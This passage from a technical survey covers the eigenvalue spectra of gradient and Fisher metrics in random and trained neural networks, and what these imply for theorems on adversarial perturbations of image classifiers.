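- d₂(l) = Σᵢ δᵢ(a)δᵢ(b), the overlap between the gradients at the two inputs.

The first two follow from a forward pass. Each uᵢ is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its values at the two inputs behave like a pair of Gaussian variables U and V. Both have variance σ_w²s₁(l−1) + σ_b², and their covariance is σ_w²s₂(l−1) + σ_b². Applying φ and averaging gives the next layer's values:

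s₁(l) = E[φ(U)²], s₂(l) = E[φ(U)φ(V)]

The recursion starts from s₁(0) = 1 and s₂(0) = 0 because the inputs are standard Gaussian. For other data, the starting values are the measured size and overlap of the inputs.

The other two run backwards from the output, where d₁(L) = d₂(L) = 1:

d₁(l) = σ_w² d₁(l+1) E[φ′(U)²], d₂(l) = σ_w² d₂(l+1) E[φ′(U)φ′(V)]

The factor σ_w² comes from passing back through a layer of weights, and φ′ from passing back through the activation function.

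The 2018 derivation of the backward formulas assumes that the weights carrying the gradient back are independent of those that determined U and V on the way forward, although they are the same weights. Karakida and colleagues later cite a proof by Yang that the formulas hold without this assumption, provided φ′ grows no faster than a polynomial. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) also gives an exact result for d₁. At every width and depth, the amount a network stretches a random perturbation on the way forward has the same distribution over networks as the amount it stretches a random vector on the way back, because J and Jᵀ have the same singular values. The result requires the backward vector to be independent of the rest of the network. This is true for a single logit of a random network, where the vector is that logit's row of last-layer weights,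 but not for a training loss.

### From gradients to eigenvalues

Theorem 5.1 of Karakida et al. gives the eigenvalue statistics of A. The derivation is easiest to follow for a network with one output and for the input block of A, which covers only perturbations of the input.

1. Write the block as RRᵀ, where column a of R is the input gradient ∇f(a) divided by √N. The N × N matrix RᵀR has the same nonzero eigenvalues, as in the small-matrix method of the previous section. Its entries are the inner products ∇f(a)ᵀ∇f(b)/N.
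2. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢδⱼ, where W and δ belong to the first layer. The inner product of two gradients is therefore a double sum over neurons j and k of δⱼ(a)δₖ(b) times Σᵢ WⱼᵢWₖᵢ.
3. When j = k, the sum Σᵢ WⱼᵢWₖᵢ is close to σ_w². When j and k differ, it averages zero and has a typical size of σ_w²/√M, with random sign, so those terms mostly cancel. What remains is σ_w² Σⱼ δⱼ(a)δⱼ(b).
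4. So every diagonal entry of RᵀR is σ_w²d₁(1)/N and every off-diagonal entry is σ_w²d₂(1)/N.

A matrix with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else has a simple spectrum. The vector (1, 1, …, 1) is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row:

λ_max = σ_w² [(1 − 1/N) d₂(1) + d₁(1)/N]

Every vector whose entries sum to zero is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue σ_w²(d₁(1) − d₂(1))/N. The eigenvalues add up to σ_w²d₁(1), so their mean for an n-dimensional input is σ_w²d₁(1)/n.

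Multiplying (1, 1, …, 1) by R gives the top eigenvector of the metric itself. The product is the sum of all the gradients, so the top eigenvector points along the mean gradient.

The small mean is expected, because the eigenvalues sum to the average squared length of the gradient, and dividing a fixed total by M dimensions gives a mean of order 1/M. The behavior of λ_max is more informative. As N grows, it levels off at σ_w²d₂(1) because gradients at unrelated inputs share a common component. If they shared none, λ_max would fall toward zero, like the 1/N value for orthogonal gradients in the previous section.

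For a hidden layer l the same steps apply with d₁(l+1) and d₂(l+1) in place of d₁(1) and d₂(1). For the full metric, which covers simultaneous perturbations of the input and every hidden layer, the matrices RᵀR of the separate blocks simply add. They all have the same top eigenvector, so their top eigenvalues add too. If M_h is the total number of inputs and hidden neurons,

λ_max = σ_w² Σ [(1 − 1/N) d₂(l) + d₁(l)/N], mean = σ_w² Σ d₁(l) / M_h

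where both sums run over l from 1 to L.

Theorem 5.1 also covers the mean of the squared eigenvalues, and here the formula in the 2019 preprint is too large by a factor of M. The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared entries of RᵀR. Dividing that by M_h gives

mean square = (σ_w⁴/M_h) [(1 − 1/N)(Σ d₂(l))² + (Σ d₁(l))²/N]

which is of order 1/M. The preprint's appendix gives the same recipe, including the division by M_h, but both the theorem and the formulas for single layers omit the resulting 1/M. An independent check confirms the correction. The mean square can't exceed the top eigenvalue times the mean eigenvalue, and that product is of order 1/M.

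### A ReLU network

One example is a ReLU network with two hidden layers, one output, no biases and weight variance σ_w² = 2. The input layer and both hidden layers have 1,000 neurons each, and the metric averages over 1,000 inputs.

For ReLU, the averages have closed forms, which Karakida and colleagues list in their 2018 paper. The derivative φ′ is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so E[φ′(U)²] is the probability that a neuron is active, 1/2. E[φ′(U)φ′(V)] is the probability that it is active for both inputs. If U and V have correlation ρ, that probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

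ρ is 0 in the first hidden layer, because the inputs are unrelated, and 1/π, or about 0.32, in the second. The correlation rises because ReLU activities are never negative, so any two inputs produce activities with some overlap. A neuron is therefore active for both inputs with probability 0.25 in the first hidden layer and 0.302 in the second.

Working backwards, d₁ is 1 at every layer, because each step multiplies it by 2 × 1/2. The overlap d₂ starts at 1 at the output, falls to 2 × 0.302 = 0.603 at the second hidden layer and to 2 × 0.25 × 0.603 = 0.302 at the first. The formulas then give these eigenvalues:

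| Perturbed neurons | Mean eigenvalue | Top eigenvalue | Average of the other nonzero eigenvalues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.0014 |
| First hidden layer | 0.002 | 1.21 | 0.0008 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.002 | 2.00 | none |
| All three together | 0.002 | 3.81 | 0.0022 |

The output is a linear function of the second hidden layer, so its gradient with respect to that layer is the same row of weights for every input. The layer's metric therefore has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which is the squared length of that row. For the input block, the mean squared eigenvalue is 0.00037. The preprint's formula would give 0.37, but the mean squared eigenvalue cannot exceed the top eigenvalue times the mean eigenvalue, which is 0.0012.

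An input has a length of about 32, and the output has a standard deviation of 1.4. A random input perturbation of length 1 typically changes the output by 0.045. A perturbation of the same length along the input block's top eigenvector changes it by 0.78, about 17 times as much.

It also changes the output by nearly the same amount, with the same sign, at all 1,000 inputs. The mean change along the top eigenvector is the length of the mean gradient, and the square of that length equals λ_max to leading order, so the change hardly varies between inputs. In this network, the most damaging shared perturbation therefore acts like a change to the output's bias.

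This explains why subtracting each output's average over the data removes the outliers of the weights' Fisher matrix, as Karakida, Akaho and Amari show in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*. The same subtraction works for the input metric, since a shift common to all the inputs cancels. But it only helps if the network recomputes the average on the perturbed data. A deployed network with batch normalization subtracts averages stored during training, so its outputs would still shift.

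With ten inputs instead of 1,000, the top eigenvalue for the input is 0.74. With a single input it is 2, the squared length of that input's gradient. Real inputs tend to resemble one another more than Gaussian noise does. If the overlap between inputs is 0.5 instead of 0, neurons respond more similarly to different inputs and the top eigenvalue rises from 0.60 to 0.95.

The example can also be used to test software. A program that computes the averaged metric should return about 0.60 for the input of such a network. The result will vary between random draws of the weights, probably by around ten percent at this width. The top eigenvalue for the second hidden layer is a sum of 1,000 squared Gaussian weights, so it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.09.

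### Several outputs

With C outputs, the logit metric is the sum of the metrics for the separate outputs. At the last hidden layer, the gradients of two logits are independent rows of random weights, which are nearly orthogonal when M is large, and they stay nearly orthogonal when passed back through the same lower layers. Each output therefore contributes a separate outlier in the direction of its mean gradient. These C outliers are about equal in size, so the mean eigenvalue is C times as large as with one output, while λ_max stays the same.

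Karakida and colleagues tested this on tanh networks with three layers of weights, M = 500, N = 1,000, ten outputs, σ_w² = 3 and σ_b² = 0.64. They computed every eigenvalue of the full metric and of the input block for 100 random networks, and compared the histograms with the predicted outlier. The spectrum was distorted as the theory predicts. Under the theory, only ten of the full metric's 1,500 eigenvalues per network are outliers. Since the experiment used Gaussian inputs and random weights, it tests the mathematics at a realistic width, but not whether the assumptions suit real networks.

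At a finite width the outliers are not exactly equal. For the last hidden layer, they are the eigenvalues of a matrix of inner products between C random rows. By a standard result of random matrix theory, they lie between (1 − √(C/M))² and (1 + √(C/M))² times the theoretical value. With C = 10 and M = 500, these factors are 0.74 and 1.30. Because the top eigenvalue is the largest of the ten, it will usually be well above the theoretical value in a network of this size, and this excess does not indicate a mistake.

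The formula no longer holds when there are as many outputs as hidden neurons. It is far from applying to GPT-2-small, which has about 65 times as many possible tokens as numbers in its last hidden state. If the model's last layer had random weights with σ_w² = 2, all 768 eigenvalues of the logit metric on that state would lie between about 100 and 165, because so many independent rows cover every direction about equally. For the weights' matrix with many outputs, Karakida and colleagues could give only upper and lower bounds.

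### The effect of the softmax

Karakida and colleagues found in experiments that the outlier eigenvalues of the averaged Fisher metric are widely spread, whereas those of the logit metric are bunched together.

When N is large, the C mean gradients are nearly orthogonal and have the same length, so the outliers of the Fisher metric are approximately λ_max times the eigenvalues of the C × C matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, averaged over the inputs. Suppose the ReLU network had three outputs and predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for every input. The eigenvalues of this matrix would be 0.33, 0.13 and 0. The input would then have three outliers near 0.60 under the logit metric, but only two under the Fisher metric, at 0.20 and 0.08.

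One outlier always disappears, because a step along the sum of the mean gradients raises every logit by about the same amount, and such shifts have zero length under the Fisher metric. Karakida and colleagues state that the softmax version of the weights' Fisher matrix has C large eigenvalues, but the same argument applied to that matrix gives C − 1 when there are many inputs. Their proof uses a single direction to bound all C eigenvalues from below, but that direction need not lie in the subspace required for the second and later eigenvalues.

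*Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) also finds one fewer outlier than there are classes, in a simplified random model of the gradients with respect to the weights. It adds a rule for the outliers' sizes. If the probabilities are sorted from largest to smallest, each nonzero eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ lies between two neighbouring probabilities. In the example above, the eigenvalue 0.33 lies between 0.7 and 0.2, and 0.13 lies between 0.2 and 0.1. If all the probabilities are equal, the nonzero eigenvalues all equal 1/C and the outliers are close together again. The spread therefore comes from uneven predictions, which random networks with weights of this size usually make.

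Softmax also shrinks the outliers. By Sun's bound, the top eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is at most 1/2, so every eigenvalue of the Fisher metric is at most half the corresponding eigenvalue of the logit metric. With ten equally likely classes, the outliers in the ReLU example would fall from 0.60 to 0.06.

### When the mean gradient vanishes

Karakida and colleagues require a non-centred network so that the overlaps are positive. This condition matters for the weights' matrix because a gradient with respect to a weight contains the activity hⱼ as a factor. In a tanh network without biases, two unrelated inputs produce activities with zero overlap, so the large outliers can disappear.

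For inputs and hidden neurons the condition is stricter than necessary, because only the overlap of the gradients matters. The simplest counterexample is a linear network without biases, which is centred but has the same gradient at every input, so the overlap is maximal. Another is a network with one hidden layer, no biases, σ_w² = 2 and the error function erf, which is shaped much like tanh, as its activation. The closed forms in the 2018 paper give a cosine of 0.6 between this network's input gradients at two unrelated inputs. The cosine is only 0.5 in the ReLU network of the same depth.

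The condition is also not sufficient for the input block. A network with no biases and the absolute value, |u|, as its activation function is a counterexample. The activation function is non-centred because |u| has a positive average. But reversing the sign of the input leaves every activity unchanged, so the gradient at −x is the negative of the gradient at x. The mean gradient over Gaussian inputs is therefore zero, so d₂(1) is zero and the input block has no outlier of order 1. The full metric still has one, since d₂(L) = 1 for any activation function.

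A more useful condition for the input is therefore that the gradient, averaged over the data, is not zero. If the squared length of this mean gradient in a trained network is much smaller than the top eigenvalue, some other mechanism produced the outlier.

### Depth, architecture and the rest of the spectrum

The theory assumes infinite width and a fixed number of layers, and its results depend strongly on depth. In a ReLU network without biases, each hidden layer multiplies the squared length of the gradient by σ_w²/2. With ten layers of weights, d₁(1) is therefore about 38 when σ_w² = 3 and about 0.002 when σ_w² = 1. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same exponential growth or decay for the largest singular value of the Jacobian, with a critical value of σ_w² = 2.

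Even at the critical value, where the gradient's length does not change with depth, the outlier shrinks as layers are added. With each extra layer, the active neurons differ a little more between inputs, so the gradients have less in common. In the ReLU example, the top eigenvalue for the input falls from 0.60 with three layers of weights to 0.28 with five and 0.08 with ten, while the mean eigenvalue stays at 0.002. A deep random network is therefore much less sensitive than a shallow one to a perturbation shared across inputs.

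Convolutional and residual networks need their own calculations, which Karakida and colleagues leave to future work. In a convolutional layer, many neurons apply the same small filter at different positions. This makes it doubtful that the terms with j ≠ k can be dropped, particularly at the first layer, where a filter may have only 27 weights (three by three pixels in three colours). Residual networks add each layer's input to its output. According to the 2018 paper, their order parameters diverge at extreme depth, so the result depends on how width and depth grow together.

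The bulk, meaning all the eigenvalues below the outliers, is also more spread out than the derivation suggests. Step 4 gives 0.0014 for each of the other 999 nonzero eigenvalues for the input in the ReLU example, but that is only their average. They differ because each entry of RᵀR has a small random error, and when N is comparable to M these errors together are as large as the eigenvalues themselves. For 1,000 independent random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, with no preferred direction, the Marchenko–Pastur law spreads the eigenvalues from zero to four times their average, which here would be about 0.0056. The true spread is probably wider because the gradients all pass through the same weight matrices.

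This theory gives no formula for the full bulk of A's eigenvalues. For the weights' matrix, Karakida and colleagues could show only that the largest eigenvalue, once the outliers are removed, lies between a constant and a multiple of √M. Their experiments showed that it stays near the lower end. Random matrix theory gives more complete results for two related matrices, the neural tangent kernel and the conjugate kernel, which consists of overlaps between hidden activities. According to *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026), repeated use of Marchenko–Pastur equations gives the whole spectrum of both.

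### After training

In very wide networks, training can move each weight so little that the weights' Fisher matrix for the logits hardly changes. Karakida and colleagues observed this in a ReLU-type setting with M = 2,000, where the matrix's top eigenvalue stayed constant during training. The top eigenvalue of the softmax version fell toward zero as the predictions became confident. These results don't establish that the random-weight spectrum of A also survives training.

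The metric on inputs can change a lot during training even when no single weight moves far, because it depends on the input gradient of the function that the network computes, and training has to change that function. In a linear model f = wᵀx, for example, the metric for the input is wwᵀ, which training replaces completely, while the matrix for the weights is the average of xxᵀ, which doesn't depend on w.

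Training replaces the random outliers with structure that depends, at least in part, on the task. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) studies the averaged metric under a different name, for inputs and for hidden layers. It cites evidence that a trained predictor's metric comes to resemble that of its target function after surprisingly few examples. It also builds on a conjecture by Radhakrishnan and colleagues that, in a trained network, each layer's matrix WᵀW takes on the structure of the averaged metric at that layer's input. A random network doesn't have this property. In the ReLU example, the eigenvalues of the first layer's WᵀW range from 0 to about 8 with no outlier, whereas the metric has a clear one. Agreement between the two matrices would therefore be a sign of learning.

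*Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) cites a finding by Oymak and colleagues that trained networks, including convolutional ones, often have a Jacobian with a few large singular values. The averaged spectrum of a random network with a few outputs looks much like this, so these outliers alone don't show that a network has been trained. Training can also create outliers that don't reflect the task. In the model of *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, they arise from the randomness of training on one example at a time and lie in directions unrelated to the target function.

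A theory of the trained spectrum would have to combine the random and learned parts. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) does this for the weight matrices by writing each one as its random starting value plus a few terms, each the outer product of two vectors. Those vectors depend on the starting weights, so the learned part is not independent of the random part. The same difficulty would arise for A, because its gradients pass through all of these matrices.

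## From the average spectrum to one input

An attacker who tailors a perturbation to one image needs the metric at that image, not an average over a dataset. For a network with a single output f, the logit metric at an input x is ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of f at x. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is ‖g‖², with eigenvector g.

In the three-layer ReLU network of the previous section, a step of length 1 tailored to one input changes the output by √2 (about 1.41), while the best step shared across inputs changes it by 0.78.

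### The worst direction and a random direction

To first order, a step of length ε along g changes the output by ε‖g‖, and a step of the same length along a random unit vector u changes it by εgᵀu. In n dimensions, the average of (gᵀu)² over random directions is 1/n of the top eigenvalue, so the root-mean-square change is √n times smaller than the change in the worst direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and the factor is 55.

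A typical Gaussian input also has a length of about √n, or 55, so a perturbation of length 1 is less than 2 percent as long. Suppose the network is linear, f(x) = gᵀx, with random weights. The input's direction is then random relative to g, so the output is typically only about as large as the change from a step of length 1 along g. A step of about that length along g or −g, whichever opposes the output, cancels it and can change its sign. Random noise would have to be about as long as the input to have the same effect.

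The gap between the worst and the typical change is smaller with several outputs. The squared change averages trace/n over random directions, and with C outputs the top eigenvalue lies between trace/C and the trace. The ratio of worst to typical change is therefore between √(n/C) and √n, or between 18 and 55 for CIFAR-10's ten classes. A wide random network is near the lower end because its logit gradients are nearly orthogonal and about equally long.

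### How depth changes the gradient

By the backward formula for d₁, each hidden layer multiplies the squared length of the gradient by χ = σ_w² E[φ′(U)²]. In many networks the variance of U settles down after a few layers, and χ is then the same at every layer. L layers together contribute a factor of χᴸ. As Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, explain, the value χ = 1 separates two regimes:

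- In the ordered regime, χ is below 1 and gradients vanish exponentially with depth. The network also makes different inputs more alike. According to *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), the correlation between their activities approaches 1 over a depth scale of −1/log χ layers, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9.
- In the chaotic regime, χ is above 1, gradients explode and the network drives nearby inputs apart.

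On the critical line between them, the gradient keeps its length. Small departures from this line compound with depth, so over 50 layers χ = 1.1 multiplies the squared gradient length by 117, and χ = 0.9 divides it by 194. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) finds the same regimes in convolutional networks.

A longer gradient doesn't necessarily make a network easier to attack, because the output may have grown too. The relevant quantity is |f|/‖g‖, the length of the step that would bring the output to zero if the network were linear. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and f(x) = gᵀx holds exactly. The linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is therefore

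|f|/‖g‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the input. Rescaling the weights has no effect on this angle. With ten layers of weights, raising σ_w² from 1 to 3 multiplies the top eigenvalue by 59,049 and leaves the estimated distance unchanged. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, show that the gradient of such a random network points in a uniformly random direction. So |cos θ| is typically about 1/√n, and the estimated distance is about ‖x‖/√n, just as for a linear network.

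Tanh networks behave differently because their activities cannot exceed 1. In the chaotic regime, the gradient grows with depth while the output stays about the same size. With χ = 1.1 and 50 layers, the gradient is 11 times as long, so the estimated distance shrinks to one eleventh. But the function also bends more sharply, so the linear estimate is reliable only over a shorter distance.

### Jacobians with as many outputs as hidden neurons

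Pennington and colleagues calculated the whole spectrum at one input for a different Jacobian, J, the derivative of the last hidden layer with respect to the input. Every layer has M neurons, so J is an M × M matrix with M singular values. These are the factors by which J stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, and their squares are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. By the chain rule, J is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of slopes φ′. Free probability, a branch of random matrix theory, gives the spectrum of such a product from the spectra of its factors.

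On the critical line, the squared singular values average 1 at any depth but can vary widely around that average. The table gives results for ten layers, using the formulas from the 2017 paper and its sequel, *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2018).

| Activation | Weights | Variance of squared singular values | Largest squared singular value |
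| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Gaussian | 10 | 28.5 |
| ReLU | Gaussian | 20 | 54.4 |
| Linear | Orthogonal | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU | Orthogonal | 10 | 25.8 |
| Hard tanh, 1% of neurons saturated | Orthogonal | 0.10 | 1.1 |

When all the singular values are close to 1, the network has dynamical isometry, meaning that it stretches every direction by about the same amount. ReLU networks can't achieve this because each layer switches off half of the neurons. Networks with hard tanh, which is the identity between −1 and 1 and constant outside that range, can achieve it, but only if few neurons are saturated and the weight matrices are orthogonal. Orthogonal weight matrices preserve all lengths and angles, up to a common scale.

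With Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value grows in proportion to the depth L, so the singular value itself grows as √L. The formula is for the square, but the 2017 paper says in one place that the singular value grows linearly, and Sokół and Park (2018) repeat this in *Information Geometry of Orthogonal Initializations and Training*.

Dynamical isometry is meant to speed up training. Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and found that those that started closer to isometry learned faster. But isometry doesn't protect a classifier from attack. Even if the hidden layers stretch all directions equally, adding a single output leaves a metric with one nonzero eigenvalue, and the gap between the worst direction and a random one is again a factor of √n.

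A classifier with few outputs also has a different spectrum because each logit averages over the singular values of J. Each logit has gradient Jᵀw, where w is its row of last-layer weights. In a random network, w is independent of J and has components along all of J's singular directions, so the squared length of Jᵀw is close to σ_w² times the average squared singular value, or σ_w²χᴸ. A few large singular values hardly affect it. To leading order, Gaussian and orthogonal weights with the same χ give the classifier the same top eigenvalue.

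The spread does affect how much the gradients of different logits vary in size. In the ten-layer ReLU network with Gaussian weights and a width of 1,000, the randomness of w alone gives ‖Jᵀw‖² a standard deviation of about 20 percent of its mean, compared with 4 percent under perfect isometry.

### Theorems on adversarial examples

For nonlinear networks, the estimate of ‖x‖/√n needs a proof that the output changes sign within about that distance. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first such proof for networks whose layers narrow sharply. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removed the narrowing condition for networks with one hidden layer, and Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to deeper ReLU networks. *Adversarial Examples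 in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limits on width. The most recent result, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), covers convolutional networks.

All these theorems concern a single-output network with random Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers, and an input chosen without knowledge of the weights. They hold with high probability over the weights.

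| Theorem | Activation | Condition on widths | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | Each layer is a vanishing fraction of the one before | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth case | Smooth | Hidden layer less than exponentially wide in n | One gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU case | ReLU | Hidden layer between about n log² n and exp(n^0.24) | One gradient step |
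| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | Narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Almost any | All widths grow with n, at any rate | One gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Smooth | Number of channels falls by a constant factor per layer | One gradient step |

Gradient flow takes infinitely many tiny steps, following the gradient as its direction changes. In every case, the perturbation's length is about ‖x‖/√n, up to constants and, in some theorems, slowly growing factors. The constants can be large, and in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem they grow exponentially with the number of layers.

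Daniely and Mehalel call this distance essentially the smallest possible, because a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of that order. This example shows that no smaller bound can hold for all random networks, but some individual networks could have a closer boundary.

For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof also works with a single direction for all inputs. This direction is the sum of the hidden neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. It is the direction of the mean gradient over Gaussian inputs, since each neuron is active for half of them, and is therefore the top eigenvector of the averaged metric. In a wide network it makes an angle of 45 degrees with the gradient at a typical input, so a shared perturbation has to be about 1.4 times as long as one tailored to a single input. The attacker also has to choose the perturbation's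 sign according to the input's class.

### Why a large gradient is not enough

The function f(t) = 1 + 0.1 sin(100t) has value 1 and slope 10 at t = 0, so a linear estimate predicts that it reaches zero at t = −0.1. But f never falls below 0.9, because its slope reverses before the function has moved far.

Bubeck and colleagues bound the error of the linear estimate. If a gradient step would change a linear function by η, the actual change differs from η by at most

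|η| × max ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ no longer than the step. Taking η = −2f(x) therefore guarantees a change of sign if the gradient changes by less than half its length within that distance. Daniely and Schacham use a weaker property, which is that the gradient stays long throughout a ball around the input. This is enough for gradient flow, but a single step could still go wrong if the gradient turned.

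In a network with one smooth hidden layer, the gradient changes little over a short step because no single neuron has much influence. Bubeck and colleagues show that a step of length 1 changes it by roughly 1/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, but a short step switches few of them. For a Gaussian input with 3,072 dimensions, a step of length 1 changes the input's direction by about one degree and switches about 0.6 percent of the neurons in the first hidden layer.

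These switches accumulate with depth. The order-parameter formulas of the previous section give the angle between the gradients before and after such a step in a very wide ReLU network. The gradient changes by 11 percent of its length with one hidden layer, 33 percent with ten and 69 percent with fifty. One gradient step is therefore reliable in a shallow network, but the error bound no longer guarantees this by a few dozen layers.

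This calculation assumes that the step direction does not depend on the weights, but an attacker steps along the gradient, which does depend on them. Montanari and Wu split the first-layer weights into two parts, one that determines how the neurons respond to x and one that is independent of those responses. The gradient is almost entirely a random combination of weights from the second part. They then need to prove only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the input, which lets them drop the limits on width.

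Bartlett and colleagues also give an example in which linearity fails completely. They prove that, with probability at least 0.9, a ReLU network with at least n³ layers and suitably large widths has almost the same output for all inputs of a given length. The output then has the same sign for every input, so no adversarial example exists at any distance. Yet their result about the gradient's direction holds at any depth, so the linear estimate still predicts a change of sign at about ‖x‖/√n. The top eigenvalue does not distinguish this network from a shallow one that is easy to attack.

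With 3,072 inputs, n³ layers is about 29 billion, so the example is a demonstration of principle. Montanari and Wu describe it as exponentially deep, but n³ is polynomial. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and n³ layers.

### How far the theorems apply

The theorems explain why attacks succeed in random networks, but their conditions are too strict to apply to networks of practical size. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) neurons, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is a constant. Even with C = 1 and one hidden layer, this requires more than 10⁷⁰⁰ neurons. Such large exponents usually come from the method of proof rather than the width at which the effect begins, and Bubeck and colleagues observed the effect in experiments on deeper networks.

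Daniely and Mehalel's convolutional theorem requires the number of channels to fall from layer to layer and to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of pixels. But an image classifier typically starts with three colour channels and expands them to dozens in its first layer. The theorem also excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would cover it.

Some input distributions produce short distances to the boundary even when the weights are not random. Montanari and Wu point out that if inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any classifier that assigns a substantial share of them to each class has a boundary close to most inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier puts half of the inputs in each class, at least half of them lie within 0.67 of the boundary, whatever the dimension. A linear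 classifier attains this limit, so no classifier that splits the inputs evenly is more robust on such data by this measure.

Real images are not Gaussian, and people classify them without being fooled by tiny perturbations. Daniely and Schacham therefore argue that the interesting cases are those where a robust classifier exists. Their theorem covers such cases because it holds for any fixed nonzero input. It also explains why gradient methods find the perturbation, which the isoperimetric argument does not.

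### What survives training

The gap between the worst direction and a random one remains after training, because a network with one output has a rank-one metric whatever its weights. Training can change the length of the gradient relative to the output and the distance over which the network is nearly linear.

Part of the random gradient can also survive training. In a fully connected network, each training example changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a multiple of that example's input. Without weight decay, the weights therefore never change in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. If some pixels are zero in every training image, as in the corners of MNIST images, the first layer responds to those pixels the same way before and after training. An attacker can exploit this sensitivity even though it has nothing to do with the task.

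For a ReLU network without biases, the identity |f|/‖g‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ| also holds after training. Training can therefore increase the first-order distance to the boundary only by turning the gradient towards the input or its negative, not just by making the outputs larger. The angle θ is easy to measure in a trained network and doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, so it is a useful complement to the top eigenvalue.

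Daniely and Schacham measured distances to adversarial examples directly in a small experiment. They trained networks with two to eight layers to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits, and scaled every image to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√n, the scale for a random network, was 1. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. A distance of three units would be three times that scale but only 11 percent of the image's length. The experiment did not include the same networks before training, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of using real images.

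Theory for trained networks is more limited. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 proof that two-layer ReLU networks are not robust after training if gradient flow fits all the training data and there are at most about √n examples (55 for CIFAR-10 images). Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Training can weaken the link between the gradient and successful attacks. Bubeck and colleagues recount that networks trained on one-step adversarial examples gained some resistance to one-step attacks but remained vulnerable to many-step attacks.

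The top eigenvalue also varies more across inputs after training. In a very wide random network, ‖g‖² is nearly the same for all inputs of the same length. Zhang and colleagues found a far larger spread on trained classifiers, but they used the Fisher metric, so differences in the network's confidence probably account for some of it.

Karakida and colleagues suggest that the top eigenvector may be related to adversarial attacks, but say this needs careful study. Even in a random network, it can be a poor direction for an attack. With ten classes, the logit metric at one input has ten nearly equal eigenvalues, and the top eigenvector is a random mixture of the ten logit gradients. To change the prediction from one class to another, an attacker has to change the difference between the two classes' logits, and the best direction for that is the difference between the logits' gradients. A step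 of the same length along the top eigenvector typically changes the logit difference only about a third as much.

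## Measuring sensitivity to changes in hidden neurons

A perturbation can also start inside the network, such as when low-precision arithmetic rounds a neuron's activity or a researcher changes it on purpose. The metric for a hidden layer is the pullback of the output metric through the layers after it. Computing it takes almost no extra work once the input metric is available. Comparing eigenvalues across layers is harder because each layer's activities have their own scale.

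### Working back from the output

In a fully connected network, where the sums in layer l are u = Wh + b, let D be the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(u) at the current input. A small change dh in layer l−1 changes the activities of layer l by DW dh. If G(l) is the metric on layer l, the metric one layer earlier is therefore

G(l−1) = WᵀD G(l) DW

The calculation starts from the output metric H. Each step multiplies the current metric on both sides by one layer's Jacobian, and the final step gives the input metric. The last layer has no activation function, so its D is the identity.

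In *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems*, Pehle and Slotine (2026) use this construction to design a training method, and point out that carrying one factor of the matrix backwards is enough. If G(l) = RRᵀ, then G(l−1) has the factor WᵀDR. For the logit metric, R starts as the identity and has one column per class. With ten classes and layers of 1,000 neurons, a step takes about 10 million multiplications instead of 2 billion. The columns of R are gradients that backpropagation to the input already computes, so a program only has to save them at each layer.

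A small network shows the steps:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), f = 3h₁ + 4h₂

At the input (1, 1), the activities are (1, 2) and both neurons are active. R is 1 at the output, (3, 4) at the hidden layer and (3 + 4, 4) = (7, 4) at the input. The top eigenvalue is the squared length of R, which is 25 at the hidden layer and 65 at the input.

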